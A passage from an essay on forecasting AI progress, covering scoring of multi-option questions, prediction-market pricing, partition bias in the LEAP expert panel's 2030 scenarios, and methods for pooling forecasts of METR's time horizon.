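Since $\ln p$ is negative, a longer list always raises the score, unless $p$ is already 100%.

| Probability given to the correct option | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options | 23 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −232 | −66 | −11 | +27 |
| 40% | −32 | +34 | +56 | +71 |
| 80% | +68 | +84 | +89 | +93 |

A forecaster who puts 40% on the correct answer does worse than chance when there are two options but much better than chance when there are eight, because the baseline falls from 50% to 12.5%. That is reasonable if all eight companies have a real chance of winning. But if six of them have no real chance, everyone knows to ignore them, and beating 12.5% takes no skill. On a list as long as Polymarket's, even a forecaster who gave the winner 10% would get a positive score.

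Long lists also shrink the score differences between forecasters. The gap between putting 40% and 80% on the correct option is 100 points with two options but 22 points with 23 options. Peer scores don't have this problem because they don't divide by $\ln N$, so they are better for comparing people across questions with different numbers of options.

### Prices that add up to more than 100%

Polymarket and Kalshi sell a separate contract for each option, so prices needn't sum to $1. If the Yes contracts cost less than $1 in total, a trader can buy one of each and collect $1 from the winner. If they cost more than $1 in total, the trader can buy No on all $n$ options, of which $n-1$ will pay $1 each. These trades push the total back towards $1.

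Prices that add up to more than $1 don't always guarantee a profit. In February 2026, Octagon AI recorded Kalshi prices of 88 cents for one Claude model, 14 cents for another and 1 cent for each of eight others, or $1.10 in all. But the ten No contracts cost $9.00 and only nine were certain to pay out $1 each, so a trader who bought all ten could count on no profit, even before fees. Most of the excess came from the eight models priced at 1 cent, since Kalshi's prices move in steps of 1 cent and can't show a chance of 0.1%.

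In another set of Kalshi prices, for the best AI at the end of 2026, four companies' chatbots totaled $1.04. Buying No on all four cost $3.02 and guaranteed a payout of only $3. To get probabilities from such prices, a reader should first take the midpoint between each contract's buying and selling prices, which lowers the total for these four to $1.01.

Saguillo and colleagues found larger gaps in Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Counting only gaps of at least 5 cents per dollar while the outcome was still in doubt, they found at least one in 662 of 1,578 markets with several options. They estimate that traders made about $40 million from mispricing of all kinds, including about $29 million from buying or selling across the options of a single market.

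The count of 662 may be too high, because the researchers carried old prices forward for up to two and a half hours when nobody was trading, and traders may not have been able to exploit some of the gaps. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore uses a narrower definition, requiring an identifiable way to collect the profit before or at settlement. It also notes that gaps can persist when collecting the profit is costly or ties up money. For example, a full set of Yes contracts bought for 98 cents earns about 2%, which isn't attractive if the trader has to wait a year. Polymarket shortens the wait by letting traders exchange a No share in one option for a Yes share in each of the others.

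Rescaling prices to add up to $1 is a mistake if several options can come true. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* shows a market where every company that reached first place during 2025 would resolve Yes, so the prices could correctly add up to $2 or $3.

### How the list changes the forecasts

Even when the probabilities add up to 100%, they may depend on how the question writer divided the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) showed that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares, or $1/N$ for each of $N$ options. They suggest that people start from equal shares (an "ignorance prior") and then adjust too little for what they know.

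The bias can persist in markets, even though traders who spot it can profit. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested for it in four settings in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. In the first, a two-hour laboratory market, the prices of separate ranges summed to 0.85, but the same ranges merged into one option had a price of 0.707, according to The Journalist's Resource. It also reports gaps of 0.267 for financial questions, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for the weather.

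The second was a several-week field experiment in which people traded contracts on 16 teams from the 2006 NBA playoffs and 16 from that year's football World Cup. Participants' probabilities for the same outcomes were 0.20 higher for basketball and 0.15 higher for football when the outcomes were listed separately.

The other two settings were existing markets, where the researchers couldn't vary the list. One was a market in economic statistics, used by traders at major financial institutions. The other was horse racing, with 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* explains that bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, which fits a pull towards $1/N$. Small races may differ from large ones in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that other theories could explain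 any one of the four results, but argue that none explains them all.

Arbitrage can't correct this bias within a single market. If traders overprice five outsiders and underprice the favourite, the prices can still add up to exactly $1. To correct them, somebody has to notice that they are wrong and risk money betting against them.

The effect may be smaller than the early studies suggested. For *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) recruited 603 Americans and repeated several experiments from 2003. The originals varied the wording of a question without changing its content, for example by asking either whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the week or which day would be. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Most of the results held up, but the effects were weaker and some didn't replicate consistently.

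The same contrast exists between "Will Google have the best model?" and "Which company will have the best model?". The first wording may pull people towards 50%, which could be one reason the probabilities in question groups add up to more than 100%.

### Correcting for the list

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the person's real view and an equal share. A simple version, with $s_i$ for the real view of option $i$ and $\lambda$ for its weight, is

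$$p_i = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{N}$$

Suppose Dana really thinks there is a 4% chance that a Chinese company will have the best model, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. If the list has Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and "any Chinese company", she gives the last option 7%. If the question writer replaces that option with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, her answers for those five add up to 14%.

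Anyone who knows $\lambda$ can solve the equation for $s_i$ and recover the 4%. To estimate $\lambda$, the question writer could show each version of the list to a random half of the forecasters and compare the totals. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that the bias persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and they recommend corrections based on models of this kind.

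A single value of $\lambda$ probably won't suit everyone, though. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and ten options, every option would get at least 2%, yet Kalshi's traders priced eight of ten models at 1 cent. People who know that a company has no chance don't seem to raise its probability toward an equal share, so correcting their forecasts could produce negative probabilities.

A simpler precaution is to name only the companies with a realistic chance and group the rest under "Other". For the question about Chinese companies, a separate yes-or-no question would give a second estimate to compare with the total from the list. If the two estimates differ widely, the wording or the list is probably affecting the answers. Bins for a benchmark score have the same weakness, but there the question writer can avoid dividing up the possibilities by asking for quantiles.

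## Three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 as answer options

A scenario option such as "rapid AI progress" describes the overall state of the world, so somebody has to judge whether the real world resembles it, whereas a leaderboard can settle an option such as "Google". The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, therefore asked its members to forecast the panel's own future judgement. Their answers closely resemble probabilities, and the institute at first published them as probabilities.

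LEAP began in June 2025 and sends out five or six questions roughly once a month. By its first report, in November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, made up 28% of the expert respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave these respondents' answers less weight, which barely changed the results.

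In the first survey, respondents read three scenarios for the end of 2030 and estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel to choose a scenario and will use the result to settle the question.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
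| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

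The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same time.

On average, experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves about 49% for the moderate scenario. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, and the public gave it 26%.

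### What the 23% could mean

The question asked for a *share*, the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid". A reader might instead take 23% as the experts' *belief*, the probability that progress will be rapid, or as the probability of a *verdict*, that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, who helped persuade the institute to correct its report, showed how far apart these can be. Give titotal's numbers to Dana. She believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she thinks the panel's verdict will be "rapid" with 90% probability. If it isn't, she still gives that verdict 20%, because she suspects the panel of being a little too impressed by AI. Her probability for the verdict is

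$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 0.36$$

So Dana's belief of 23% becomes a forecast of 36%. Her forecast would be higher than her belief even if the panel were unbiased. If she thought it had a 10% chance of getting the answer wrong either way, she would say 28%, because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely, which makes the panel more likely to report it wrongly than to miss it.

Suppose Dana expects about 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. She has to submit a single number for the share, although she expects the result to be near either 86% or 20%. Her best answer depends on how the institute measures the error.

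| Dana's answer | Expected squared error, in squared percentage points | Expected absolute error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,002 | 15.2 |
| 23% | 920 | 16.8 |
| 35% | 771 | 23.3 |

Dana's best answer under squared error is the mean of her distribution, which is 0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20, or 35%. Under absolute error it is the median, 20%, because each point she adds to 20% increases her error by a point with 77% probability and reduces it by a point with 23% probability. Neither answer matches her actual belief, 23%. LEAP scores single-number answers by squared error, so Dana should say 35%.

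A forecast share is also a poor guide to the forecaster's probability for the verdict. If Eli is certain that 40% of panelists will choose "rapid", 35% "moderate" and 25% "slow", he gives "rapid" a 40% share but a 100% probability of being the verdict. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compares this with elections, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

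Bouchard's other analogy supports LEAP more than Bouchard intended. In it, a forecaster predicts what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since the question was asked. A forecaster who gives an eruption a 51% chance expects nearly all of them to say yes or nearly all to say no. Bouchard thought this person would have to answer 100%, which would not reveal the 51%. That is correct if forecasts are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. The forecast share can therefore match the forecaster's probability exactly if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. Volcanologists would come close to meeting that condition, but experts choosing between three long descriptions of AI probably won't.

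### How the institute reported it

The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report, dated 10 November 2025, reported the experts' answer as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. A footnote described the answers as probabilities that panelists would choose each scenario. The caption of the results chart, on page 141, correctly described them as estimated proportions of the panel. The institute's blog post was the least accurate. It gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, without mentioning the panel or that the question asked which scenario would match best.

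Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, soon agreed in the comments under Bouchard's post to add the words "best matching", but at first defended calling the results probabilities. By 2 December the institute had changed the report's wording, so that the average expert now "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to the blog post.

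The new wording matches the question, but it can't show which question people had in mind when they answered. One forecaster who took part had told Bouchard that the figures were probabilities, and later admitted that he had misread the question. The full question runs to more than three pages, nearly all of them about the scenarios, so he is unlikely to be the only one. (The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis because forecasters read it in opposite ways.)

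The estimate of what experts believe depends heavily on which question they answered. If they all answered the belief question by mistake, their average belief in rapid progress was 23%. If they all answered the share question correctly and had Dana's view of the panel, it was about 5%, because 0.05 × 86 + 0.95 × 20 is about 23. The true average is probably between these two figures, but the data can't narrow it down further.

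### No option for less than "slow"

Bouchard's original complaint was that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. In that scenario, AI does many hour-long tasks as well as a competent human assistant, produces songs as good as a major label's and works as a household robot. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Someone who expected AI to stagnate therefore had no scenario to choose.

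Murphy replied that "best matching" covers this case. If AI falls short of the slow scenario, that scenario is still the closest of the three. The instructions also told respondents that progress might be uneven and asked them to choose the best overall fit.

This addresses the narrow worry that no option might come true. "Slow" works like an open bound on a numeric question, since it covers the scenario and everything below it. But as with an open bound, very different expectations get grouped together. The 28% for slow combines people who expect capable assistants with people who expect almost no improvement on 2025, and nobody can separate them. "Rapid" has the same problem because it has to cover anything beyond its scenario.

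The "best matching" wording does less to address the other half of the complaint, that the scenarios may act as anchors. A respondent who sees household robots under the heading "slow" may conclude that sensible people expect at least that much. The way a question divides the possibilities can also shift answers, as it can with lists of companies. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the results showed no sign of a serious problem, since respondents gave "slow" only 28% and so can't have found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that a high figure for "slow" could equally have been taken as proof that respondents had seen past the framing. If so, the 28% isn't evidence that the framing was harmless.

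Bouchard is right about this. Only giving a random part of the panel a second version of the question would show the size of the effect. It could be small, but Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the format mattered enormously. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave a "1 in X" chance and saw examples such as being struck by lightning. Murphy plausibly attributes this to a special difficulty with very low probabilities, which would not apply to 23%.

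The slow scenario may not be so ambitious. Murphy reported that some respondents thought AI had already reached it in 2025. In that scenario AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 already goes well beyond that in mathematics. The same is not true of robots. By 2030 the panel may have to choose a single scenario for a world that is rapid in some rows of the table and slow in others, which makes the split among panelists even harder to predict.

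A fourth option, such as "less progress than in the slow scenario", would have added one line to a very long question. Tereick agreed that the question could have included one. Murphy's reason for keeping to three was that every addition makes the survey more tiring and the answers worse, which is a good argument against adding a fourth page of description but not against adding one line.

### Making the panel the judge

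Murphy argues that asking about the panel makes the question scorable. No dataset will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", and people may well disagree about it, but a survey of the panel will produce a number. The institute can then pay people for accuracy and find out who forecasts well. Asking panelists about their peers also helps because someone who will call any outcome "rapid" can still give an honest and useful forecast of what everyone else will choose.

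The drawback is that each answer combines a view of AI with a view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it. Someone else may answer 50% because he thinks half the panel will say "rapid" whatever happens, and both would get the same score.

Forecasters also have to guess who will be on the panel. According to the question, the panel was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and the institute would recruit a new panel with that mix if the membership changed significantly. By the November report, computer scientists were 22% of the experts and economists 20%. If the two professions judge AI differently in 2030, the choice of panel could move the result by several points without any change in AI.

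So the reply justifies including a question about the panel, but not omitting the question about belief. LEAP's first survey already had a question that the institute will never score, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues called it inherently subjective and offered prizes for good explanations instead. They could have done the same with the scenarios. That question also has options for very low impact, and experts gave a 16% chance that AI will matter no more than the video recorder did.

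LEAP's later question about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists is clearer, because respondents can tell that they are forecasting the panel's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute also defined AGI fairly tightly, as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This leaves the panel less to disagree about, so a forecast of its verdict is closer to the respondent's own belief about whether AGI will exist.

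### The same scenarios in an economic survey

Several of the same researchers used the three scenarios again in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average. They gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match. The researchers checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100% and followed up with those whose answers didn't make sense.

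The average economist gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The paper's summary reports this as a 61.4% probability of moderate or rapid progress, again without mentioning the panel. This omission is less serious when the question asks for the panel's verdict than when it asks for a share, because the answer is at least a probability. But reading it as the probability of the progress itself still assumes that the panel will be right.

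LEAP included a shorter version of this survey in February 2026, and an appendix to the paper compares the two. These are the medians, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Group | Slow, economic survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economic survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% (17 to 60) | 25% (15 to 40) | 10% (7 to 20) | 20% (10 to 30) |
| AI experts | 30% (17 to 60) | 20% (10 to 30) | 15% (5 to 20) | 23% (12 to 30) |
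| Superforecasters | 41% (30 to 66) | 26% (15 to 34) | 10% (5 to 15) | 15% (10 to 28) |
| Public | 30% (20 to 60) | 28% (20 to 35) | 19% (5 to 25) | 20% (15 to 29) |

LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected faster progress. Karger and colleagues suggest that the two samples differed, and that timing may have mattered because most answers to the economic survey came earlier. Answers in the two surveys were much closer on what each scenario would mean for the economy. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 2030 growth of 3.3% in one survey and 3.0% in the other.

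Wording may also have contributed to the difference, if LEAP's February survey still asked for shares. Someone who is 80% sure that the panel's verdict will be "slow" might expect only 55% of panelists to choose it, so shares should bunch together more than probabilities do. The answers for slow do bunch together more in LEAP in all four groups. Asking for shares would also raise low figures such as the economists' 10% for rapid. It wouldn't alone explain why the economists' median for slow fell from 40% to 25%, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

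The distinction matters in practice because researchers now use the scenarios as conditions in other questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The overall risk is the average of such figures, weighted by each scenario's probability. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, Dana's belief of 23% in rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%, whereas mistakenly using her share of 35% would give 4.8%.

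### Asking for the belief and the forecast separately

titotal proposed splitting the question into parts:

- What probability do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress is rapid, in your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? (The same for slow and moderate.)

The first part asks for the belief, and only the other two can be scored. If the survey became too long, titotal would drop one of those two. Seeing the parts side by side should also stop people from answering one when they mean another.

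The verdict is the better of the two scorable parts to keep. The institute can score it with the Brier score as soon as the panel has chosen. The conditional shares are harder to score, because "in your own estimation" means each forecaster decides in 2030 which of her three answers counts. If Dana's estimate for "moderate" were the most accurate, she could improve her score by declaring that progress had been moderate. The institute could still collect the conditional shares without scoring them, since they show how far each expert trusts the panel.

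## Combining forecasts of METR's time horizon

Published forecasts about AI usually combine many people's answers. The method of combining them hardly matters when people roughly agree, but it can determine the result when their answers differ by a factor of a hundred. Answers can easily differ that much for the *time horizon*, a measure of AI ability from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

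### How METR measures it

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person $t$ hours, the model's chance of success is

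$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

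*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Forecasters who disagree slightly about that rate will soon disagree widely about the horizon in hours. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 420 hours after three years, while one that doubles every four months reaches about 6,100.

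The measurements are also noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

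On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were also getting harder to measure. A forecaster has to predict the figure METR will publish, so her uncertainty should include these measurement errors too.

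### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% quantile of around 15 and an 80% quantile of around 40. In February, prices on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied a slightly lower median of between 20 and 21 hours, with a 5% chance of less than 8 hours and a 5% chance of more than 50. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

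The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about the 80% horizon instead, in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question fixed the date and asked for the longest horizon by the end of 2026, while the other fixed the length and asked when AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The institute combined each group's answers by taking the median.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year for eight-hour tasks |
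|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies one doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run trend almost exactly. But METR's result for Mythos, published three days before the survey closed, was 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of December had happened by early May.

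The experts' two medians are also inconsistent with each other. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The medians instead put it at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and at eight hours only in 2030, which would require growth to slow to one doubling in roughly three years. Each expert may still have been consistent, since the two medians can come from different people, and some may have taken "eight hours or more" to include much longer tasks. The mismatch may also be another case of people answering differently depending on whether a survey fixes the date or the amount.

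The institute's summary of the survey gives only medians for the time horizon, so readers can't tell whether the typical expert gave an eight-hour horizon by December a 2% or a 20% chance, or how far the experts disagreed.

### Two forecasters a factor of 100 apart

Suppose that in May 2026, with the record at 3.1 hours, Dana and Eli forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2028. Dana expects growth to slow to one doubling every 19 months, so her median is 10 hours. Eli expects a doubling about every four months, so his median is 1,000 hours. Each submits a bell curve on a log axis, with a 90% interval that extends a factor of three on either side of the median. Dana's interval runs from 3.3 to 30 hours and Eli's from 333 to 3,000.

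The *arithmetic mean* of their medians is 505 hours, half the sum of 10 and 1,000. The *geometric mean* is the square root of their product, or 100 hours. The arithmetic mean depends very little on Dana's forecast. If she cut her median to 1 hour, the arithmetic mean would fall by less than 1%, while the geometric mean would fall by more than two-thirds. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the geometric mean is usually the better summary. Here it is also a sensible forecast, since the seven-month trend leads to about 70 hours.

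Whole distributions can be combined in two main ways. *Averaging probabilities* means choosing an amount, such as 50 hours, and averaging the forecasters' probabilities that the outcome will be at or below it. *Averaging quantiles* means choosing a probability, such as 5%, and averaging the amounts the forecasters give for it. With $F_i$ for the cumulative distribution of forecaster $i$ out of $k$, the two pools are

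$$F_{\text{prob}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{\text{quant}}^{-1}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i^{-1}(p)$$

Averaging probabilities gives the same combined forecast on any scale, but the result of averaging quantiles depends on the scale. For example, the average of 10 and 1,000 hours is 505 hours on a linear scale and 100 hours on a log scale.

| Method | Median | 90% interval | Chance of 50 to 200 hours |
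|---|---|---|---|
| Average quantiles on a log scale | 100 hours | 33 to 300 hours | 70% |
| Average quantiles in hours | 505 hours | 168 to 1,515 hours | 8% |
| Average probabilities | 100 hours | 4 to 2,350 hours | 0.8% |

Two of the methods give a median of 100 hours, but they differ on how likely a result near 100 hours is. Averaging quantiles on a log scale makes 100 hours the most likely result. Averaging probabilities gives two peaks, around 10 and 1,000 hours, and puts almost no probability between them, where the median falls.

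The table below gives the log scores at three possible outcomes, with density measured per factor of ten. Higher is better.

| Outcome | Quantiles, log scale | Quantiles, hours | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −4.72 | −15.36 | −0.41 |
| 100 hours | +0.32 | −2.62 | −5.62 |
| 900 hours | −5.09 | −0.06 | −0.39 |

Averaging probabilities scores best by a wide margin if the outcome is 12 hours, and averaging quantiles on a log scale scores clearly best if it is 100 hours. Averaging quantiles in hours scores narrowly best at 900 hours because it gives a forecast closer to Eli's, but for the same reason it scores very badly at 12 hours. The same method comes first at each outcome under CRPS on the log axis.

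Averaging Dana's and Eli's probabilities keeps at least half of each forecaster's density everywhere, so the combined forecast's log score can never be more than ln 2, or about 0.69, below that of the better forecaster. Averaging quantiles has no such limit, and on a log scale it does badly whenever either Dana or Eli turns out to be right.

Using a log scale assumes that every tenfold increase in task length is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the log of human time. This supports using a log scale for multi-hour tasks but provides little evidence about 1,000-hour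 tasks, which are far longer than METR thinks it can measure reliably.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler made the best-known case for averaging quantiles instead of probabilities in 2013. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) summarises it. If every forecaster is calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide. Averaging their quantiles always gives a lower variance than averaging their probabilities, and it did well in surveys of professional economic forecasters.

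The extra width comes from disagreement. When the individual curves have the same shape and width, averaging quantiles keeps that width and moves the centre. Averaging probabilities adds the spread between the centres:

$$\text{variance of the pool} = \text{average variance} + \text{variance of the centres}$$

Dana's and Eli's curves each have a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude, and their centres are one order of magnitude either side of 100 hours. Averaging their probabilities gives a standard deviation of √(0.29² + 1²), or 1.04, more than three times that of either curve. This seems perverse if both are calibrated and know different things, because combining their knowledge should make the forecast more certain.

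But Dana and Eli are almost certainly not both calibrated. Even if their errors always went in opposite directions, the gap between two calibrated forecasters this confident would have a standard deviation of only 0.58 orders of magnitude. Their gap is 2 orders of magnitude, or 3.4 standard deviations. At least one of them is far too confident, and averaging quantiles keeps the overconfidence while moving the centre to a value that both consider nearly impossible. Their intervals also look too narrow because each spans a factor of nine for models that nobody had built, while METR's own interval for Opus 4.6, a model it had already tested, spans a factor of about eight when converted from 95% to 90%.

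If their medians were 70 and 140 hours, the choice of averaging method would hardly matter. Averaging quantiles would give an interval that extends a factor of 3 above and below the combined median, and averaging probabilities would give one that extends a factor of 3.4.

Later evidence is mixed and differs by field. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices in which averaging probabilities was more accurate than averaging quantiles, and a third in which it was less accurate. The two methods did about equally well for wave heights. A study of quarterly economic growth and inflation favoured averaging quantiles with more weight on forecasters who had scored well. In several studies that asked experts for distributions, averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate, and the researchers warned that averaging quantiles understates uncertainty.

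The expert studies are probably the closest match to forecasts of AI. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) used judgements by 530 experts on 580 quantities from their own fields whose true values could be checked. The median of the experts' combined distribution was a better point prediction than a combination of their separate medians. So collecting whole distributions can help even someone who wants a single number.

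Averaging quantiles works better when forecasters are calibrated or too cautious and disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence. For example, it suits several versions of one trend model if past forecasts show that their intervals were wide enough. Averaging probabilities works better when forecasters are overconfident or hold rival theories, such as "growth will stall" and "growth will accelerate", one of which may be right. Forecasts of time horizons several years ahead are more likely to fit this second case.

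If a survey has collected only a few quantiles from each person, the analyst can average them without further assumptions, but would have to guess the rest of each person's distribution to average probabilities.

### Methods in between

Taylor and Meng propose *angular combining*, a compromise between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities. On a chart of cumulative distributions, it averages along a sloping line, whereas averaging quantiles uses a horizontal line and averaging probabilities uses a vertical one. In their example of two bell curves with centres three standard deviations apart, the combined curve has a single peak unless the line is within about five degrees of vertical.

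All these averages have the same mean. A sloping line always gives a lower variance than averaging probabilities and, under certain assumptions, a higher one than averaging quantiles. Forecasters can choose the angle that would have scored best on past data. This makes sense for weekly COVID-19 deaths, one of Taylor and Meng's applications, because new results keep arriving. AI forecasters have only a few resolved questions about time horizons, so a fitted angle would mostly reflect luck.

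The effect of an angle also depends on the units of the axis. At 45 degrees, Dana and Eli's combined 90% interval is 4.8 to 2,100 hours if one unit is a factor of ten, but 6.7 to 1,490 hours if the axis goes from 0 to 1 and covers 1 to 10,000 hours. So forecasters can't simply reuse an angle that worked for another question.

*Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (November 2026) gives a method for combining experts' medians or intervals when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. The method produces a single number, not a distribution. It minimises the worst-case increase in squared error compared with someone who has seen all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. Song, Wang and Kong assume that the outcome lies within a fixed range and that each additional expert's information is worth no more than the last one's.

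With $n$ experts, their best rule puts a weight of $1/n$ on the average of the reported medians and the rest on the midpoint of the range. For intervals, the rule depends on how much probability they cover. If they cover at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, the safest forecast is the midpoint of the range, whatever the experts say. That threshold is 71% for two experts, so 80% and 90% intervals already exceed it. The guarantee is best with much narrower intervals, covering about 37% for two experts and 17% for ten.

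The rule gives odd-looking results for Dana and Eli. On a log axis from 1 to 10,000 hours, the average of their medians and the midpoint are both 100 hours, so the forecast is 100. If the range ends at 100,000 hours, the midpoint moves to 316 and the forecast to 178, although neither has changed their mind. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 10,000 hours, the forecast is about 2,750, nearly three times Eli's median.

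Song and colleagues' rule is cautious because it guards against the worst case, which may be nothing like the real one, so it is a poor way to produce a published forecast of the time horizon. Their analysis is more useful for deciding which questions to ask, because it shows that a set of wide intervals can guarantee little about the average outcome.

### How Metaculus pools each format

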